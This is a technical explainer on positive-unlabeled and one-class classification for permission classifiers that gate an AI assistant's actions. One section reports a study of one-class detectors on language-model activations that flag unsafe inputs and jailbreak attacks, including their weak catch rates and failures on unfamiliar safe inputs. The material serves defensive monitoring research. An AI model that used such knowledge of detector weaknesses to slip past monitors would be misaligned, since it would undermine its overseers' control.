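Halving all the scores, however, leaves the result at −0.51, because the formula determines only the ratios between scores. The method therefore sets the scale by assuming that some actions are certain to be permitted and giving those a score of 1. Estimators of π rely on much the same pure-region assumption. If 50 of the 450 logged lookups are forbidden and refund amounts are missing, the true chances of being permitted are 89% for lookups and 44% for refunds, but the method would give 100% and 50%.

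VPU's results vary widely. Liu and colleagues tested it and four other methods on 20 tabular datasets. VPU ranked items better than the other methods on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.895, but did no better than chance on three others. Its average AUC of 0.752 was the lowest of the five.

Sevetlidis and colleagues' AngularPU also trains without π. A network converts each item into a point on a sphere, and training pulls the labeled positives toward a single direction, the prototype. Unlabeled items get a neutral label of 0.5, and an extra loss term pushes them apart to keep them from gathering around the prototype. The classifier accepts items whose direction is close enough to the prototype's.

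The method was the most accurate of those compared on STL-10, a set of photographs, with 99.4% against 97.0% for the next best. It also led on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, with 79.1% against 73.0%. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.4%, while the best method reached 97.2%. The comparison is uneven because the testers took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper and started their own image network from one pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10's labeled images.

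The method doesn't remove the need for π altogether, because the best cutoff for closeness depends on π in its theoretical model. The experiments choose the cutoff that maximizes a score on validation data, and computing that score normally requires true labels. A single prototype may also represent permitted actions poorly, because a lookup and a refund have little in common except that both are permitted.

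### Learning better features

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the last layer classifies. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that PU methods fall short of ordinary supervised training mainly because their representations of positives and negatives overlap. The best earlier PU method that uses no extra negatives reached 75.39% on the CIFAR-100 image data set, compared with 89.65% for supervised training.

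NcPU pulls together the representations of items that appear to belong to the same class. Since the labels are partly guesses, some pairs are wrong, and these have the most influence under the usual loss. For example, if a correct pair has a similarity of 0.9 (where 1 is identical) and a wrong pair has a similarity of 0, the usual loss pulls on the correct pair less than half as hard as on the wrong one. NcPU takes the square root of this loss, apart from a constant factor, which makes the pull on the correct pair about 1.4 times as strong as the pull on the wrong one.

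NcPU uses pseudo-labels to form the pairs. Every item in the unlabeled pool starts with a negative label. NcPU keeps an average representation for each class and gradually moves each item's label toward the class whose average is closer. Without a constraint on these updates, the labels drift toward positive. In one unconstrained run on CIFAR-100, the classifier found 98.7% of the positives, but a third of the items it accepted were negative.

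NcPU therefore marks an item as certainly negative whenever the classifier is confident enough. It also keeps the item's gradually updated label and returns to it if the classifier's confidence later drops. The classifier found 87.3% of the positives with this fallback but only 0.5% without it, when it rejected almost everything. With the fallback, 89.1% of the items it accepted were positive.

The alignment loss also improves older methods. In the figures below, uPU and nnPU used the true value of π, and all the PU methods had 1,000 labeled positives.

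| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| uPU | 69.43 | 61.68 |
| uPU with alignment | 97.35 | 83.71 |
| nnPU | 83.25 | 71.22 |
| nnPU with alignment | 97.03 | 87.81 |
| NcPU | 97.36 | 88.28 |
| Supervised | 96.96 | 89.65 |
| Supervised with alignment | 98.75 | 94.56 |

On CIFAR-100, NcPU comes within 1.4 points of ordinary supervised training, but it is 6.3 points behind supervised training that also uses the alignment loss. On satellite images of disaster damage, NcPU has an overall accuracy of 87.6%, against 88.5% for supervised training. The gap is larger in F1 score, which combines precision and recall for damaged buildings: 64.8 against 73.3.

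All five data sets contain images, and NcPU relies on image augmentation, which randomly alters a picture without changing its class. Logged actions have no equally safe alteration, because changing one digit of an amount or account number can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one.

### Using a model trained in advance

PUICL, a model by Liu and colleagues, classifies an operator's data without being trained on it. It is a small transformer with about 1.23 million parameters, which they trained on artificial PU problems. For each problem, a randomly generated network produced the features and true classes, and the model's task was to recover the classes from a few labeled positives and an unlabeled pool. Training took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. An operator gives the model a table of demonstrations and unlabeled actions, and it returns a probability for each unlabeled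 action in one pass.

Models of this kind for ordinary classification usually process each test item separately. PUICL lets all the rows influence one another, because the makeup of the pool helps show which items are positive. It also gives unlabeled rows a special marker, because the usual practice of filling in missing labels with the average known label would mark the whole pool as positive, since every known label is positive.

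On the 20 tabular datasets, PUICL had an average AUC of 0.882, against 0.841 for the next best method, and an average accuracy of 80.2%, against 78.6%. A method built on best bin estimation had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.759 against 0.758. The researchers aimed for a pool that was half positive in every dataset, which is a fairly easy balance.

The model trained on artificial problems with 5 to 20 features, 100 to 300 labeled positives, and unlabeled pools half to twice as large as the set of positives. The support log would partly fall outside this range. To stay within the limit on pool size, an operator with 120 demonstrations would have to submit the log in parts of at most 240 actions. The training problems also assume SCAR, so the model does not correct for biased demonstrations. It also does not return an estimate of π.

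### When one class is rare

If only 1% of the pool is positive, the term πa adds little to the risk, and a classifier can achieve a low risk by rejecting everything. Zavitsanos and Paliouras address this with iFPU, a version of nnPU that uses the focal loss. With their settings, this loss is −(1 − p)³ ln p for a positive item to which the model gives probability p. A positive with p = 0.1 counts about 16,000 times as much as one with p = 0.9 under this loss, compared with about 22 times under the ordinary logarithmic loss, so training concentrates on the positives that the model is missing.

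iFPU was tested on 14 data sets in which between 1% and 14% of the items were positive. Either a quarter or three quarters of the positives, chosen at random, were labeled. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking would score about 0.06 on average. All the methods below use decision trees.

| Area under the precision-recall curve | 25% of positives labeled | 75% labeled |
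|---|---|---|
| Pool treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| uPU | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| nnPU | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| iFPU | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| PU Hellinger random forest | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Complete labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The PU Hellinger random forest chooses each split by how well it separates the estimated positives from the estimated negatives. It matched or beat iFPU here, but its estimates depend on the SCAR assumption. The type of model mattered more than the correction. uPU, nnPU and iFPU all scored between 0.12 and 0.14 when they used a five-layer neural network instead of trees.

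In a permission log, the forbidden actions may instead be the rare ones. If π is 0.95, they make up only 5% of the population, and u − πb estimates their contribution to the loss as a small difference between two much larger quantities. An error in b then changes the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in a direct measurement of the loss on forbidden actions would. The focal loss does not remove this source of error.

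### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of positives, simple features, c known | Rescaling | Scores that are not accurate probabilities |
| Hundreds of positives, simple features, π known | uPU with a linear model | A wrong π where the classes overlap |
| Hundreds of positives, at most 20 features, π unknown | PUICL | Data unlike its artificial problems |
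| Large pool, flexible network, π known | nnPU | False permits if π is too high |
| Large pool of images, π unknown | NcPU | Wrong pseudo-labels |
| Positives rare | iFPU or a PU Hellinger random forest, with trees | Biased selection of positives |
| Negatives rare | Label some negatives | The cost of finding them |

The support operator has 120 demonstrations and a few simple features, so a sensible start is a linear model trained with uPU at both ends of the estimated range for π. A deep network would add a risk of memorization and have little to learn from so few demonstrations.

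The operator should also consider whether to find some forbidden actions. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result comparing the guaranteed errors of PU learning and ordinary training for models that are not too flexible. With n_P positives, PU learning with n_U unlabeled items has the better guarantee than ordinary training with n_N negatives if

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

With π = 0.6, 120 demonstrations and 1,000 logged actions, the inequality holds for up to 21 known forbidden actions. A supervisor who reviewed about 55 random actions from the log would find roughly that many. If π were 0.95, the inequality would fail even with one known forbidden action. The formula compares guarantees and does not predict actual errors, but it suggests that an hour of review could help more than a better PU algorithm.

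## Drawing a boundary from positive examples alone

All of these training methods need a pool, and an operator may not have a usable one. The assistant may not have gone live yet, or its old log may no longer resemble the requests it receives. The operator then has only the 120 demonstrations. The closure rule can use them only if the operator can name a class of rules that contains the policy. One-class methods instead need a measure of how similar two actions are, and they accept an action if it is similar enough to the demonstrated ones.

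### The one-class support vector machine

An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues extended the method to unlabeled data in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). Since there is no second class, the one-class version separates the data from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero.

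The method maps each action x to a point φ(x) in a space with many dimensions. It then chooses a direction w, an offset ρ, and a shortfall ξᵢ for each of the n demonstrations:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every demonstration i

The inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ measures how far a point lies in the direction of w. The boundary is where this product equals ρ, and the first two terms push it away from the origin, toward the data. A demonstration on the wrong side has a positive ξᵢ, which adds a penalty whose size the operator sets through ν, a number between 0 and 1. With 120 demonstrations and ν = 0.05, each unit of ξᵢ adds a penalty of 1/6.

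Nobody has to compute φ(x), because the solution depends only on inner products between mapped actions, and a kernel gives these directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

which equals 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The classifier accepts an action x if

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

so it compares the action with each demonstration and takes a weighted average of the similarities. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn), which is 1/6 here. Demonstrations with a positive weight are the support vectors, and the classifier can discard the rest.

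A demonstration outside the boundary always has the maximum weight of 1/6. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 6 of the 120 demonstrations can fall outside, and at least 6 must be support vectors. ν sets both of these bounds, a result called the ν-property. The result covers only the training demonstrations, so the classifier may refuse new permitted actions much more often than 5% of the time.

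### How kernel width changes the boundary

Suppose staff demonstrated four refunds: $10 and $40 at 12:00, and $10 and $40 at 15:00. If $10 and one hour each count as one unit of distance, the four refunds form a square. By symmetry they get equal weights, so each new refund's score is its average similarity to the four, and all four lie exactly on the boundary.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
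| Score needed (ρ) | 0.256 | 0.322 | 0.645 |
| $25 at 13:30 | 0.105, refused | 0.368, accepted | 0.779, accepted |
| $45 at 13:30 | 0.144, refused | 0.307, refused | 0.659, accepted |
| $60 at 13:30 | 0.022, refused | 0.126, refused | 0.463, refused |

With a width of 1, the classifier accepts almost nothing except the four refunds, and it rejects a refund right in the middle of them. With a width of 3, the boundary is nearly the circle through the four refunds, and at 13:30 the classifier accepts amounts from about $4 to $46. It accepts all four demonstrations at every width, so testing it on its training data would not show which width is best.

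### The smallest enclosing sphere

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) presented in *Support Vector Data Description*, replaces the flat boundary with a sphere. A good description, in their view, covers the data without including superfluous space. The method looks for the center c and radius R of a small sphere that contains most of the demonstrations:

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

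subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every demonstration i

It rejects an action whose squared distance from the center exceeds R². After the mapping, the center can have too many coordinates to optimize directly. Chang, Lee and Lin note that Tax and Duin therefore solved an equivalent problem with one weight for each training item. The center is the weighted average of the mapped items.

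With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class support vector machine give the same classifier. Expanding the squared distance from the center shows why:

‖φ(x) − c‖² = k(x, x) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖c‖²

For a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so only the middle term, the weighted similarity, varies from one action to another. The higher an action's similarity score, the closer it is to the center.

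SVDD and the support vector machine can differ greatly with other kernels. If the kernel is the plain inner product of amount and hour, SVDD draws a circle around the four refunds. The support vector machine draws a straight line between them and the origin, a refund of $0 at midnight, and accepts everything beyond the line. A $500 refund at 15:00 is farther from the origin than any demonstration, so the support vector machine easily accepts it.

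### Learning the features together with the boundary

Kernel methods often need hand-picked features when the data are images or text. Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trains a neural network to produce the features. In the simpler of its two versions, the network turns each item into a point φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights, and training minimizes the average squared distance from a fixed center:

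(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

A new item's anomaly score is its distance from c. The other version has a radius and a parameter ν, as SVDD does, and Ruff and colleagues proved that the ν-property also holds for it.

The network can minimize the distance perfectly by sending every input to c. It then gives every action the same score, permitted or not, which is known as hypersphere collapse. Ruff and colleagues identified three ways it can happen:

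- If training can also move the center, the network can set all its weights to zero. Every input then produces the same output, and the center moves there.
- If a layer has bias terms, which are constants added to its output, it can ignore its input and output only the constants. Later layers can turn these into c.
- If an activation function has an upper limit other than zero, as the sigmoid does, a very large weight on a feature that is always positive can hold it at that limit. It then works like a bias term.

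Their remedy is to keep the center fixed at the average of the untrained network's outputs, leave out all bias terms, and use activation functions with no upper limit, such as ReLU. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists other remedies, including freezing the feature network, penalizing features that vary too little, and adding some negative examples.

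Liuliakov, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs*, trained the center together with the network, despite the warning against this in the 2018 analysis. Their detector still separated most attacks from normal traffic. The analysis proves that the collapsed solution is optimal, but training can stop before reaching it.

A network that avoids complete collapse can still discard information that matters for the decision. Perera and colleagues say that good one-class features should be compact, so that items of the class lie close together, and descriptive, so that other classes lie elsewhere. The Deep SVDD objective rewards only compactness. If the demonstrated refunds range from $1 to $50, the network can bring them closer together by ignoring the amount, even though the policy depends on it.

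Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each test treated one of ten classes as normal and trained on that class alone. Averaging their AUC figures over the ten classes gives the following:

| Average AUC (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM / SVDD | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| Isolation forest | 92.3 | 55.5 |
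| Deep SVDD | 94.8 | 64.8 |

The deep method helped on digits but had no advantage on photographs, where three of the four methods scored about 15 points above chance. The comparison slightly favored the support vector machine, because the testers chose its kernel width using a tenth of the labeled test images.

### Nearest neighbors and densities

Some scores need little or no training. The simplest is the distance from a new action to the nearest demonstration. This score treats a given distance the same everywhere, although lookups may be nearly identical to one another while refunds vary widely. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around an item with the density around its neighbors. If demonstrated refunds are typically 3 units apart and lookups only 0.1 units apart, a distance of 3 units from its neighbors is ordinary for a new refund but very unusual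 for a new lookup.

Kernel density estimation averages the kernel similarity to all the demonstrations, weighting them equally. In the example with four refunds, it gave the same score as the support vector machine, whose weights happened to be equal. A Gaussian mixture model describes the demonstrations as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The isolation forest, used in the comparison above, splits the data at random and treats items that end up alone after only a few splits as unusual.

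Density scores let the operator rank actions as well as accept or refuse them, but they tend to need more data. Ruff and colleagues point out in their 2020 review that estimating a density amounts to finding a boundary at every possible level, when the classifier needs only one. Density also measures how common an action is, not whether it is permitted. If address corrections make up 3 of the 120 demonstrations, a threshold that refuses the least dense 5% may refuse all of them.

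### The assumed background

To decide which undemonstrated actions to refuse, a one-class method has to assume something about where the negatives are. The 2020 review shows this by deriving SVDD from ordinary two-class classification. The starting point is the sum of two losses:

average loss on permitted actions + ν × average loss on forbidden actions

For a sphere, a permitted action outside the boundary costs ‖x − c‖² − R², and a forbidden action inside it costs R² − ‖x − c‖². The operator can estimate the first average from the demonstrations. The second would need forbidden actions, so the derivation assumes that they are spread uniformly over the whole feature space. Their average loss is then at most

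R² × (volume of the sphere / volume of the space)

which is at most R². Putting R² in place of the second average and dividing by ν gives the SVDD objective. Minimizing the size of the sphere is therefore a way to limit false permits, provided that forbidden actions are equally likely everywhere.

The density methods rely on the same assumption. If the background is uniform, the best classifier accepts an action when the density of permitted actions at that point is above some threshold. With enough data and properly adjusted settings, the one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also approaches this classifier.

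Real forbidden actions are rarely distributed uniformly. Suppose refund requests can be for any amount up to $500, and a classifier accepts amounts up to $60 when the policy's limit is $50. The extra $10 is 2% of the range, so the mistake looks small if we assume a uniform background. But requests for between $50 and $60 may account for half of all forbidden requests, and the classifier would permit them all.

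What counts as "uniform" also depends on how the operator records the features. Suppose the demonstrated refund is $40 at 15:00, and two new refunds are $60 at 15:00 and $40 at 18:00. If $10 and one hour each count as one unit, the $60 refund is 2 units from the demonstrated one and the late refund is 3, so the $60 refund looks more normal. If amounts are logged in single dollars, the distances are 20 and 3, and the late refund looks more normal. The features with the widest range of values dominate the distance and, according to the 2020 review, can mask anomalies in the others.

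Standardizing the features removes the effect of units, as does using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item is from the average in each direction relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Neither removes the effect of a nonlinear change, such as recording the logarithm of the amount. Suppose 45% of permitted refunds are between $0.50 and $5, and 55% are between $5 and $50. In dollars, the lower range is denser, with 10% of refunds per dollar against 1.2%. On a logarithmic scale, both ranges are equally wide, so the upper one is denser. A detector that has to exclude one range would refuse the larger refunds if it used dollars and the smaller ones if it used the logarithm. The demonstrations are the same either way, so they can't determine which scale is right.

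The assumption becomes harder to use as features are added. One direct way to apply it is to generate artificial negatives at random and train an ordinary classifier against them. Suppose the permitted actions span 90% of the range of each of 100 features. A box around them takes up 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the space, so only about 1 in 38,000 random negatives falls inside it. The rest are so far from any realistic action that the classifier learns almost nothing from them about where the boundary should go.

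### Replacing the background with a pool

An unlabeled pool provides a real background. If p₊(x) is the density of permitted actions at x and p_U(x) is the density of the pool there, then

Pr(y = 1 | x) = π p₊(x) / p_U(x)

A one-class method in effect replaces p_U with a constant. PU learning estimates the ratio from data, and changing the scale of a feature changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. (A particular classifier may still find one scale easier to learn from than another.)

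The unlabeled pool can also show where the boundary belongs. For example, large refunds are common in the log but absent from the demonstrations. A one-class method trains only on the demonstrations, so it can't use how common those refunds are in the log.

An unrepresentative pool can be worse than no pool. Suppose the operator's log comes from the weeks after a product recall and has 700 small refunds instead of 200, with the counts of all other actions unchanged. The demonstrations still have two lookups for every small refund. Small refunds' share of the pool is now 1.4 times their share of the demonstrations, and the same ratio for lookups is 0.4. An estimator that takes the lowest ratio gives π = 0.4, although 73% of the pool is permitted. Training a classifier with uPU and the sigmoid loss then favors accepting only kinds of action with a ratio below 0.8, so the classifier rejects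 every small refund. A one-class method would be unaffected because it trains only on the demonstrations.

The opposite problem arises when forbidden actions are missing from the pool. If the assistant could not delete accounts when the log was recorded, PU training gives the classifier no evidence that deletions are forbidden, and whether it accepts them depends on how it extrapolates. A one-class score would probably flag them as unlike any demonstration. An operator who expects new kinds of action could use both, and accept an action only if the PU classifier permits it and the one-class score indicates that it resembles the demonstrations.

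Researchers disagree about whether PU learning belongs to one-class classification. The survey by Perera and colleagues includes it as one kind of training data. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) excludes it because the unlabeled pool may contain other classes. For an operator, it matters more whether the background comes from live traffic or from an assumption.

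### What one-class benchmarks measure

Many published results blur this distinction. Hayashi and colleagues concluded that none of the top nine methods on the one-class CIFAR-10 benchmark was a one-class method. Some used outlier exposure, which trains on images from another data set as negatives. Others used features from a network already trained to classify many kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

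Both techniques are reasonable in practice, and Hayashi and colleagues accept pretrained features for anomaly detection in general. But a network trained to tell cats from trucks already has features that separate them, so a high score when "cat" is the normal class is weak evidence of how well the method learns from positives alone. Someone who applies the method to refunds and account deletions may have no pretrained network that distinguishes permitted from forbidden ones. The more modest results of Deep SVDD, which trained on one class without outside images, may be a better guide to how well the method would work there.

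Test data can also contain shortcuts. Liuliakov and colleagues trained their detector on 200,000 events of normal network traffic and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. The detector beat an isolation forest and the local outlier factor on all four days of attacks, but missed most of the botnet and infiltration traffic. They then noticed that most attacks came from a single machine that never appeared in the training data, so a detector could do well just by flagging an unfamiliar machine.

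To check, they copied 500 normal events, changed the sender to the attacking machine, and added them to the training data. The detector learned to treat those events as normal and still performed well, so it did not depend on the shortcut alone. If all the demonstrations came from a few staff accounts, a permission classifier might learn a similar shortcut and refuse any action from another account.

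### Detecting unsafe behavior in language models

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested one-class methods on a problem closer to judging what an agent does. They fitted detectors to the internal activations of language models using only safe data, then checked whether the detectors could flag unsafe cases. Activations are lists of numbers, often thousands long, that a model computes while processing text. Each detector used those at the last token of the model's own response. The safe data contained about 206,000 examples for each of six models. The unsafe data covered toxic language, requests for harmful content, and attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards.

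One-class methods usually work poorly with so many dimensions. Chen and colleagues argue that the data are simpler than they look, because only a few concepts are active in any one input and similar inputs share most of them. They used a sparse autoencoder to recover these concepts. This is a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For some of the models, it turned an activation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, about 100 of which were active at a time.

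Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, has four steps:

1. Convert the safe activations into autoencoder features and group them into clusters.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe data.
3. For a new input, find the nearest cluster center and add up the differences from it over the features that were kept.
4. Flag the input as unsafe if the total exceeds a threshold.

The other method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features and a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster. It scores an input by how poorly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs it.

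The table shows results averaged over the five larger models. For AUC, unsafe inputs are the positive class. The last column gives the share of unsafe inputs that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Method | AUC | Unsafe inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised linear classifier | 0.986 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
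| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |

The last column shows a much larger gap than the difference between an AUC of 0.9 and the supervised classifier's 0.986. At these rates, a detector applied to the support log would refuse 30 of the 600 permitted actions. The best one-class method would let through about 150 of the 400 forbidden ones, and the supervised classifier about 23. The supervised classifier learned from labeled unsafe examples, and Chen and colleagues regard the gap as a consequence of not assuming that the unsafe cases are known in advance. Deep SVDD did no better than chance.

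The evidence that detection depends on sparsity is mixed. A simpler method that measures the distance to a cluster center improved from 0.692 to 0.806 when it used the autoencoder's features, and selecting the most common features raised the score to 0.904. But selection made almost no difference on two of the five models and added only 0.01 on a third. Choosing the most common features separately for each cluster, which should suit local structure better, lowered the average to 0.790. The Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance also came close to the new methods without sparse features. Chen and colleagues suggest that successful methods may exploit the structure implicitly.

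They also proved a limit on how far a fitted FreqMask-KM detector can differ from one fitted to unlimited safe data. If the clusters are balanced and stable, the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(K s / n)

where K is the number of clusters, s is the largest number of selected features that vary within a cluster, and n is the number of safe examples. The size of the autoencoder's dictionary has little effect. The theorem concerns only how well the detector learns what safe data look like. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, whether unsafe inputs look different also depends on the unsafe distribution, which is the question that the assumed background leaves open.

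The detectors performed much worse on safe inputs of a new kind. Chen and colleagues added two types of harmless text that were missing from the training data, taken from a sentence-completion test and from conversations with a helpful assistant. FreqMask-KM's AUC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank safe inputs, including the new ones, as more suspicious than unsafe ones. An operator's detector would fail in the same way if staff had never demonstrated some kind of permitted action.

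A small amount of labeled data corrected most of this. Unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. FreqMask-KM's AUC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, about the same as the supervised classifier's. But the labels came from the same kinds of data as the test, so the result does not show how the adjusted detector would handle another new kind of harmless input. The adjustment also uses negative examples, so the method is no longer one-class.

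## Choosing a model and a threshold without negative examples

PU classifiers and one-class detectors both give each action a score, and the operator has to set the minimum score an action needs to run. The operator also has to choose among candidate models, since each kernel width, learning rate or stopping point produces a different one. Held-out demonstrations show how often a model refuses permitted actions, but without negative examples the operator can't directly measure how often it accepts forbidden ones.

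### Limiting false refusals

Suppose staff record 199 further demonstrations, and the operator keeps them out of training. The conformal p-value of a new action compares its score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of held-out positives that score no higher than the new action) / (number of held-out positives + 1)

To limit false refusals to 5%, the operator refuses any action with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value's denominator is 200, so an action is refused if at most 9 of the 199 demonstrations score as low or lower. To apply this rule, the operator sorts the 199 scores once, finds the tenth lowest, and refuses any action that scores below it.

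If a new permitted action comes from the same source as the 199 demonstrations, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 200. The rule refuses it only if it is among the lowest 10, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Tied scores can only make this probability smaller. This holds however the scores are computed, whether by a deep network, a one-class support vector machine or an arbitrary formula.

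The 5% false-refusal rate is an average over all the sets of 199 demonstrations that staff might have recorded. The true rate varies from set to set, and for 90% of sets it lies between about 2.8% and 7.8%. With 60 held-out demonstrations, the threshold is the third-lowest score and the average rate is 3/61, or 4.9%. With fewer than 19, the lowest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the rule never refuses anything.

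The 5% limit is also an average over all kinds of permitted action. A third of the permitted actions in the running example are small refunds, so a classifier could refuse 15% of those refunds and no lookups, and still meet the limit. The operator can prevent this by comparing each action only with held-out demonstrations of the same kind, if there are at least 19 of each kind.

A rule that refuses 5% of permitted actions does not necessarily limit false permits. If the scores were random, the rule would still refuse 5% of permitted actions, but it would accept 95% of forbidden ones. A p-value of 0.03 means that at most 3% of permitted actions, on average, would look this unusual. It does not mean that the action has a 3% chance of being permitted, and forbidden actions may look this unusual more or less often than permitted ones.

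### Working out false permits from a pool

An operator who also has a pool can infer the false permits by subtraction. The actions that a classifier accepts from the pool are a mixture of permitted and forbidden ones. If the operator knows π, and the held-out demonstrations are a random sample of permitted actions (SCAR), then

share of forbidden actions accepted = (share of pool accepted − π × share of positives accepted) / (1 − π)

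Suppose the classifier accepts 62% of the pool and 95% of the held-out demonstrations. With π = 0.6, the log of 1,000 actions contains 600 permitted ones, and the classifier accepts about 570 of them. It accepts 620 actions in total, so the other 50 must be forbidden, which is 12.5% of the 400 forbidden actions.

The result is sensitive to π. With the same two measurements, it is (0.62 − 0.5225)/0.45, or 21.7%, at π = 0.55, and 33% at π = 0.47, the lower end of the range estimated earlier. It falls to zero at π = 0.653, and any higher value would make the number of false permits negative. The operator therefore knows only that the classifier accepts between none and a third of the forbidden actions.

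Sampling error widens this range. Even if π were known to be exactly 0.6, measurements on 199 demonstrations and 1,000 logged actions would give a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. The interval gets wider as forbidden actions become rarer, because the formula divides by 1 − π. At π = 0.95, an error of one percentage point in the pool's acceptance rate changes the estimate by 20 points.

Biased demonstrations usually make the estimated share of forbidden actions accepted too low. If staff mostly demonstrated easy cases, the classifier might accept 95% of the demonstrations but only 85% of all permitted actions. The true share of forbidden actions accepted would then be (0.62 − 0.51)/0.4, or 27.5%, instead of the estimated 12.5%.

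Comparing two thresholds is easier than measuring either one. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 54% of the pool and 88% of the held-out demonstrations.

| Per 1,000 actions | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals if π = 0.6 | 30 | 72 |
| False permits if π = 0.6 | 50 | 12 |
| False refusals if π = 0.55 | 28 | 66 |
| False permits if π = 0.55 | 98 | 56 |

If π is 0.6, the stricter threshold prevents 38 false permits but adds 42 false refusals. If π is 0.55, it prevents 42 false permits and adds 38 false refusals. An operator who considers a false permit ten times as bad as a false refusal should choose the stricter threshold in both cases, even though the number of false permits remains very uncertain.

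### Two proxies for comparing models

The same subtraction can rank models. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark compares PU algorithms, use it to define proxy accuracy:

proxy accuracy = 2π × (share of held-out positives accepted) + (share of held-out pool refused)

On average, the proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π. For the looser threshold, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.38 = 1.52. Subtracting 0.6 gives an accuracy of 92%. Since π is the same for every model, the model with the highest expected proxy accuracy also has the highest expected accuracy.

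Proxy accuracy weights false permits and false refusals equally, and a small error in π can change which model or threshold scores higher. At π = 0.6 the looser threshold scores 1.520 and the stricter one 1.516. At π = 0.55 the stricter threshold scores higher, with 1.428 against 1.425. An operator who cares more about false permits than false refusals should compare weighted error counts, as in the table above.

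The other proxy needs no π. Proxy AUC compares each held-out positive with random items from the pool, where ordinary AUC uses negatives, and counts a tie as half. Some of those items are positives, which a held-out positive outranks only half the time, so on average

proxy AUC = (1 − π) × AUC + π/2

With π = 0.6, a perfect ranking gets a proxy AUC of only 0.7, and a true AUC of 0.9 gives a proxy of 0.66. The order of the models is still correct, but the differences between them shrink, so the operator needs more held-out data to detect them. At π = 0.95, a gain of 0.05 in true AUC would raise the proxy by only 0.0025.

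A proxy AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good one doesn't show whether the model's built-in cutoff is suitable. The operator has to set a threshold separately, for instance with the conformal rule.

### How the proxies did in a benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested both proxies with 17 algorithms, including uPU, nnPU, VPU and Dist-PU, on four data sets: CIFAR-10, ImageNette (larger photographs), USPS (handwritten digits) and Letter (printed letters). They divided each data set's classes into positive and negative in two ways. For CIFAR-10, the positives were airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks in Case 1, and birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in Case 2.

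For each algorithm, Wang and colleagues made three random divisions of the data and tried ten random settings on each. They recorded the network's performance every 100 steps for 20,000 steps, so they could apply each selection criterion to about 2,000 versions of the network per division. The criteria were proxy accuracy, proxy AUC and oracle accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy on validation data with true labels. Oracle accuracy can't be computed without labeled negatives, but they found that PU papers had used it widely. Many published results therefore describe models tuned with labels that the method is meant to do without.

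Proxy accuracy was usually a good substitute for oracle accuracy. On CIFAR-10 (Case 1), selecting models by proxy accuracy instead of oracle accuracy lowered the accuracy of 16 of the 17 algorithms by between 0.3 and 2.6 points. The exception was Holistic-PU, a 2023 method that follows how each item's score changes during training. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.2%.

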